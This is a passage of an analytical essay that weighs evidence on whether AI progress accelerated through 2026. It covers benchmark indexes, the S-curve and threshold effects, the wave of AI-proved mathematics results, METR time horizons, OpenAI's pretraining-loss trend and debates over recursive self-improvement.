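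It also matters who chose the tasks and when. Irpan noted that as PaLM grew, its performance improved smoothly on some of the many tasks researchers tested, leaped on others and hardly changed on the rest. Someone who collects the leaps afterwards will always have a broad and impressive list, so a list counts as evidence only if it was made beforehand.

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote such a list when they offered their bet. Besides one milestone about the size of training runs, it covered academic knowledge, school competition mathematics, Olympiad mathematics, programming, housework and driving. A commenter later noted that AI had passed all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but neither of the two in the physical world, the dishwashing robot and nearly faultless self-driving by Tesla. So AI improved across a broad range of tasks, but mainly those it could do on a computer. This is good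 evidence of rapid progress, because Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen the tasks in advance and expected AI to fail most of them. The improvements took years, though, so they aren't evidence of a jump.

In the discussion of the bet, the April 2022 post's author argued that an AI could FOOM through extremely good software engineering without being able to drive a car. If so, progress in the ability to do AI research would matter more than progress in fifty other abilities.

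The launch rate over several years is also more informative than a busy week. Keenable counted 84 releases in 2025. If the true rate had stayed at 21 a year, chance would usually move the count by about 5 in either direction, so something other than luck changed between 2023 and 2025. But the rate can rise because there are more companies, because investors are giving them more money, or because they sell each model in several sizes. OpenAI accounts for 63 of the 223 releases that Keenable has tracked since 2018. On 7 August 2025, it released GPT-5 in three sizes, which could count as one launch or three.

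Counting only the models that take the lead on a benchmark index avoids some of this. By Keenable's figures, the average gap between new leaders, over the latest five, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 days by July 2026. If short gaps were a sign of takeoff, that sign weakened in the first half of 2026, a period that included Claude Mythos Preview and the first public model of its class.

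Even a list of leading models doesn't show how far each one moved ahead, so small upgrades can make it longer, as in Lewis's imagined run of a hundred. Between 5 February and 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which score 155.6, 156.3, 158.3 and 161.0 on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic had skipped Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, it would have had half as many launches and reached the same score on the same day.

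## Why abilities can appear together while progress is smooth

When AI gets better at law, chemistry and programming within the same few months, something that all three depend on has probably improved. That improvement may have been gradual. A general ability that rises steadily can still produce long periods with few new capabilities and short periods with many, depending on the difficulty of the tasks people track.

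### One number for many abilities

Much of the evidence for a general ability comes from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and link the two with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A much weaker model scores close to zero, and a much stronger one close to 100 percent. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply once models reach that level, so the slope *α* is large.

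Nobody can observe *C* or *D* directly, so a computer program estimates them. It starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the curve matches the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but there is enough overlap to connect them. If models A and B have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C have scores on a hard one, B links A to C.

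Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects a score, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave every score the same. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method with different units.

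The S-shape alone can make steady progress look sudden. Take a benchmark with a slope of 5, and suppose the best model's ability rises by 0.55 a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found. Starting two years before ability matches the benchmark's difficulty, the best yearly scores would be 0.4, 6, 50, 94 and 99.6 percent. The jump from 6 to 50 percent looks like a breakthrough, even though ability rose by the same amount every year. Scores on benchmarks of similar difficulty rise steeply at about the same time, which is one reason Ho and colleagues warn that seeing several benchmarks top out in quick succession can mislead.

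A single estimate of each model's ability accounts for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. It explains an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers predicted the same scores they had used to estimate the abilities.

Some of the remaining variation reflects specialisation. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two factors explain most of the variance. One is roughly the general ability that the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

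A strong general factor doesn't prove that abilities have a common cause. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so two abilities that improved for unrelated reasons over the same five years would still rise together. Meta's Llama models offer cleaner evidence, because the models within each generation shared the same algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues looked at three generations, with four models in each, and found that using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 0.4 units of ability, or about eight months of progress at the usual rate. The gain ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 depending on the generation. Extra computing power isn't aimed at any particular skill, so it is a shared cause of improvement, and companies have been adding it for years.

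### A steady climb past twenty tasks

Suppose an AI's ability rises by exactly one point a month, and it can do a task once its ability reaches the task's difficulty. People are watching 20 tasks with difficulties that follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows how many would typically become possible in each half-year.

| Ability at start and end of the half-year | Tasks that become possible |
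|---|---|
| 35 to 41 | 0 |
| 41 to 47 | 3 |
| 47 to 53 | 14 |
| 53 to 59 | 3 |
| 59 to 65 | 0 |

About 14 tasks arrive in the middle half-year because 68 percent of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. Someone following the news would see no new abilities, then three, then 14, and might reasonably suspect a breakthrough.

The abilities arrive together because the tasks are similar in difficulty. If the standard deviation of difficulty were 12 instead of 3, only about four tasks would become possible in that half-year. Ability would have to rise by four points a month for 14 to become possible. So the arrival of 14 abilities in six months could reflect slow progress on tasks of similar difficulty, or progress four times as fast on tasks that vary more. To tell which, we need a separate measurement of how hard the tasks were, which a capabilities index tries to provide.

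We should expect abilities to appear in bunches because of how researchers and journalists choose tasks. A benchmark that every model passes or every model fails can't be used to rank them, so researchers write tests that are just out of reach. The benchmark difficulties that Ho and colleagues estimated have risen over the years along with model ability. Journalists select tasks in much the same way, since they don't report abilities AI already had three years ago or its continued failure at tasks nobody expected it to do.

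### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the word "emergent" for abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, such as adding three-digit numbers. As models grew, scores on these tasks stayed near zero and then rose sharply, at a size researchers could not have predicted from the smaller models' scores.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of these leaps came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit only when all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 percent. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. When the researchers used measures that gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

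Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and two colleagues identified another cause in work published in 2025. Newer models have often been trained on material that resembles the tests, which gives them an advantage over older models of the same size. The researchers trained all the models on the same test-like material before comparing them, and the sudden jumps in ability shrank as this training increased.

Both replies are about measurement, but some thresholds are real. A 100-step proof fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete the proof in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it would succeed 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. Models can repair mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. Giving partial credit would smooth the curve, but mathematicians can't build on a proof that is only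 95 percent right.

### The burst of AI-solved mathematics in 2026

AI's results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 are much harder to attribute to steady progress. The run-up took about three years. In 2023, a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and a year later it could barely solve any problems in a high school competition, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. By mid-2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put their systems level with the world's best school pupils (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

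Early in 2026, AI solved some open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, though possibly nobody had seriously tried them before. In mid-May, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, the company published ten more results, including one on a problem about quantum games that specialists had worked on for years. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay also published in August, still described the models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

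Four announcements followed within eleven weeks:

- On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down under the standard equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. The company used 10,000 AI agents and needed 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).
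- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases.
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spaced.
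- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a reward of $1 million. At the start of the year mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, as Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

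#### What batch publication explains

So many results appeared on 6 October because OpenAI chose to publish them together that day. The papers for the results that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) singled out in *The Mathocalypse* are dated from 23 September to 5 October, so the company had collected nearly two weeks' worth. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes all the results to one internal model, which makes them closer to 372 uses of one new ability than to 372 separate advances. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. If it had tried 400 of the same kind, we would expect about 37 results, even though the model would have been just as capable.

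Batching doesn't explain why two rival companies were both solving famous problems by November. Their proofs of VP ≠ VNP establish slightly different bounds, which suggests that they found them separately. But the rivals did influence each other's choice of problems. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how its work on Navier–Stokes began. The company says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and then set its model to work on all the open ones.

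The rumours probably concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the problem for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. So experts with help from models already available to customers were making progress on the problem before OpenAI tried its unreleased model on it. We would expect this if weaker AI can nearly do what stronger AI does next.

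#### Whether AI crossed a threshold or jumped

An open problem is one that people have tried and failed to solve. So while AI improved from the level of a schoolchild to that of a good professional mathematician, the number of well-known open problems it solved stayed at about zero. That number didn't reflect the improvement, just as the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't reflect the early progress of aeroplanes.

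Open problems also pile up. A mathematician may spend a career on one, as Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, did on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in September. The first model able to solve such problems could be copied and set to work on several decades' backlog at once. The October results each took an average of about three hours of the computing power behind OpenAI's premium chatbot, which Leech and colleagues estimate cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. That average excludes failed attempts. If each of those cost as much, the true cost per result would be about eleven times higher, still far less than a mathematician's pay over a career.

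The same skill can help solve very different problems. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that a trick from his own work on geometry appeared in the solutions to two of the 372 problems, and he thought the two could hardly be further apart. A model that draws on the whole literature and tries its methods where they are not usually used will make progress in many fields at once.

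Some evidence also points to a jump. OpenAI, which had test results that outsiders lack, wrote of a "step change in performance of our internal model" before the Navier–Stokes run. One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Tim Santens had thought "complete science fiction". Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, so computing power can't explain them.

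Showing that this was a discontinuity would require a trend for solving open problems before the summer of 2026 and a measure of how far the new model exceeded it. Nobody seems to have tracked that trend. Epoch AI has since built a fixed test of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says AI systems must prove or disprove them within a set budget, so higher spending can't be mistaken for greater ability. The test should make later changes easier to judge, but it came too late to measure the changes that mattered most here.

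The burst probably had two causes. A threshold and a backlog would have turned even ordinary progress into a burst, and OpenAI's model was probably also a larger step than usual. We can't determine from the number of solved problems how much each contributed.

The threshold was in proving things, not in mathematics as a whole. Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI's help. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October batch were counterexamples, which contradicts some critics' suggestion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching. Their description does fit the unit distance result.

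### Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research

In November 2026 Patel argued that the same thing was about to happen to AI research. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His argument depends on how easy it is to check success. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, a language designed for this purpose. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November nobody had retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. Automatic checking also makes it practical to try many times. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 300 independent attempts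 give it a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones.

Patel says researchers can check AI research too, by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also thinks persistence is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. A long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians, who want new concepts, but AI companies just want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. His example is the transformer, the network design used in most language models, which was published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that someone could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. A system that tirelessly combines known ideas might find many more inventions like it.

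Ord objects that AI can't ask good questions, and Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Patel's answer is strong if AI researchers already have the questions they need, but weaker if the next big advance depends on someone seeing that the field has been measuring the wrong thing.

Cindy Wu made a version of that second point on X, and Patel discussed it in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). She argued that people have to define a metric before they can improve it, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Besides text prediction, he suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and how soon it could work out general relativity if it had read nothing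 written after 1700. He added that good learning methods tend to generalise. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, but both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

Patel also has some evidence about data, a subject Wu thought he had skipped. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered text and generated synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. That makes data work easier to automate than Wu suggests, at least for pretraining.

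His list of measures is less convincing. It includes the number of mathematics problems solved, yet he says in the same conversation that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor. So an AI can do extremely well on one of these measures and still lack ordinary abilities. Patel would say this doesn't matter, because AI only needs to become very good at AI research, which will then supply the other abilities. But the researchers, human or AI, would still need a way to notice that video editing hasn't improved.

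Checking an idea is also much more expensive in AI research than in mathematics. A computer needed 17 hours to write out and verify the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, and most proofs are far shorter. Checking a new training method requires training a model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. OpenAI could afford failed attempts at more than 3,600 mathematics problems, but no company could afford thousands of failed training runs that each take weeks on tens of thousands of chips. Patel's comparison therefore works best for ideas that researchers can test cheaply at small scale, and there are many of those.

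People who follow AI closely still disagree about takeoff after the mathematics results. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of such an explosion at more than half. Both had seen the same results, and they agreed that even a 20 percent chance calls for serious planning.

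### Sudden effects from smooth progress

Patel could be right about an abrupt change in AI research even if AI's ability rises steadily. Suppose a job consists of the 20 tasks in the earlier example, and an employer needs a person until AI can do all of them. If ability rises by one point a month, AI would typically manage the first task at a level of about 44 and the last at about 56. In roughly eleven months, AI would go from being able to do none of the job's tasks to all of them, after years of improving at the same rate without affecting the job.

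Mathematicians had a similar experience in 2026. AI had been getting closer to the work of Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, for years, but it reached a problem he cared about all at once. He had thought AI's solutions to Erdős problems were cool. Then in August an OpenAI model solved a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote that this batch of results "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not".

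Understanding these results will take much longer than producing them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas and put them in a form people can follow. Three days after the proof appeared, mathematicians also had two proofs of VP ≠ VNP to read.

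## Whether AI progress has sped up since 2024

Broad measures of AI ability began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. The best known of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has stayed close to that faster trend since. Another measure, of how well OpenAI's models predict text after only their initial training, improved sharply in 2026. People disagree about whether this was a second speed-up or the fixing of an earlier problem.

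### The 2024 break in the capabilities index

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier figure is less certain because Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, and it advises caution about scores from before 2023.

Progress can also be compared by kind of model. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in explicit steps. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the recent rate at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 18. By November 2026, Ivanov was citing an Epoch AI figure of 16.6 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The estimates of 14, 15.5 and 16.6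 all fall within the December interval, so their differences are not a sign of further acceleration.

Growth of 15 points a year instead of 8 would have added about 15 extra points between April 2024 and June 2026, or nearly two years of progress at the old rate. The jump at Claude Mythos Preview equaled about five months of progress.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the break depended on the choice of curve. A flexible curve always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch compared eight curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the models released before a certain date, used it to predict scores over the next six months, and measured the error. Then it moved the date forward by one model and did the same again.

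They did this for four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index they built from several tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. So there seems to have been both a jump and a change of slope in 2024, the combination Grace noticed in older technologies. The result also held when the researchers adjusted for the growing number of releases, which can make progress look faster on its own.

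However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted each measure almost as well. The data show that progress sped up, but not whether it changed pace once or is still speeding up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained them for such conditions. But WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The acceleration may therefore not extend to AI progress as a whole.

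The index's trend has not clearly changed again since. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, a rise of 14 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for the later GPT-6 Astra. That is five points higher, or a little over four months of progress at the same rate. A model can still jump ahead in one subject while the overall record rises at its usual pace. In Lee's breakdown by subject, Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

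### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, because it requires greater reliability.

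GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes is based on how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do half of all two-hour office jobs. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people doing the tasks know as little about the background as a new contractor would, so someone already familiar with the project would probably finish sooner.

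In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. Early in 2026, METR revised its tasks, adding long ones and removing flawed ones. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports the shorter doubling times that resulted.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
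|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 and 2025, revised tasks | About 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only, revised tasks | About 3 months | 16 times |

The last row covers a single year, so it is the least reliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, also gives a doubling time of four months. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in the horizon to October 2024 and puts it at 40 percent, compared with 90 percent for its own index. These estimates all show the horizon growing faster than before, from 40 percent faster to about twice as fast.

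The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, however, and that bias might not cancel out. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

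The same proportional increase in task length can also mean very different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Models would have seemed to improve unusually fast as they went from 3 to 30 minutes. That can't explain the growth since August 2025, because GPT-5 was already past 30 minutes.

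On the 80 percent chart in *METR Time Horizons*, readers saw faster improvement as companies expanded reinforcement learning, then a return to the old slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. If they are right, the speed-up in reliable performance lasted only about a year. The 50 and 80 percent horizons had previously risen together, so noise in the recent 50 percent figures might explain why they now differ, and one commenter reported that some METR staff thought so too. METR's own page describes the two trends as very similar, and there are too few models to settle the question.

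By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the newest models reliably. METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, and now warns on its page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours in February. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from there, it would have reached about 57 hours by November.

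METR focused on this problem in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports Epoch AI's suspicion that the speed-up has been strongest where computers can check the work.

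The benchmark may not reflect how well models perform on real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success, estimated from models' index scores, with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Such a gap does not by itself show that progress on real work is slower, and METR had already said that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, the benchmark's growth rate will also be a poor guide to progress on real work.

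### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss comes from an earlier stage of a model's development than either of these measures. A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the ones before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this number over all the tokens in a text.

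A model's loss would be 0 if it were certain of every correct token, and 0.69 if it gave each one a 50 percent chance.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques make use of what it has learned. If so, loss measures something more basic than a test score does. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks became too easy.

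GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. These differences look small compared with their effects when converted into probabilities. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37 percent chance, GPT-4 40 percent and the mathematical model 47 percent, and the expected abilities would arrive at about 50 percent.

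### OpenAI's sharp turn in 2026

The published loss figures cover 13 models, which were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. The ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and METR's range is 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

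The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was nearly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's pretraining had also improved quickly before the slow period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow rate and about six months at the fast one.

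Averaging over the flat years gives a smaller speed-up. If the model at 0.76 was the one behind the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, or about 0.043 a year, which is twice the slow rate instead of seven times it.

The shape of the curve may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new method uses fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a better model could have the same loss as an older one. That would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was.

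Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve for OpenAI's models was an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artefact possible but unlikely. Ord also objected to measuring loss on code, since companies have trained recent models more heavily on it. Ivanov tested this objection on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well usually predicted the others well too. Ivanov concluded that the choice of code makes little difference, but the tests did not include the OpenAI models whose curve is in dispute.

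### A repaired process and a research backlog

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a lasting acceleration. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work and couldn't fully use the improvements its researchers kept finding. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, the company produced a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

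OpenAI could then expand its training runs quickly, because it already had more computing power than its earlier runs had used effectively. Outside estimates suggest that a very large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and the model that gw thinks solved Navier–Stokes would have been long enough.

On this account, the bend appeared because two years of ordinary human research reached the public within a few months. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. Unlike an explanation that begins with faster research in 2026, this hypothesis explains the long flat stretch as well as the steep one. It is still a reconstruction from public remarks and guesses about which model did what, and gw doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

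If gw is right about the backlog, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. If AI has permanently sped up research, loss should keep falling at least as fast as it is now. Nine months of data after the bend are not enough to tell which is right.

Anthropic's record is useful here because its pretraining did not stall the way OpenAI's did. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A repair at OpenAI probably explains much of the sevenfold change, but it can't have sped up Anthropic's pretraining,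 so it probably doesn't explain all of the industry's improvement.

### Why loss broke its trend and the indexes did not

Neither Epoch AI's index nor the METR Capability Index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that this is because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more of it, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem. Progress in the second ability can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. Techkoll adds that METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

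Suppose an index rose 14 points in 2025, with 2 from better prediction and 12 from better reasoning, and another 14 in 2026, with 9 from prediction and 5 from reasoning. Prediction loss would fall much faster in 2026 than in 2025, but the index would rise at the same rate in both years.

There is good evidence for the second ability. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. The 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the current rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes the same point about Anthropic's models, which improved greatly through reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss.

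Ivanov estimated the size of this effect across many models. At a fixed loss, open-weight models gained 6.9 index points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress in this group came from something that loss doesn't measure.

METR's explanation requires a coincidence, in which gains from reasoning slowed at about the time gains from prediction grew, and by a similar amount. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reasoning to prediction, or if the easy gains from reasoning had run out. Or growth in the index may have sped up by too little for anyone to notice yet. If its slope had increased by half in February 2026, the record would have been only about 5 points higher by November. The 90 percent interval for a single model can be wider than that. Epoch AI gives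 a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Todd's five indicators

In spring 2026, soon after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* named five things to watch over the following three months. Because Todd chose them in advance, they are a fairer test than a list of impressive results collected in December.

| Indicator | Evidence in the spring | What followed |
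|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 percent success | Predicted at about 6 hours | No clear answer |
| Next major releases on Epoch AI's index | Mythos Preview thought to be on trend | On trend |
| Anthropic's revenue | Growing about tenfold a year | Spring figures only |
| Better estimates of uplift | Staff guesses of four times | METR's study at Anthropic |
| Price of computing power | Up 30 percent in four months | Spring figures only |

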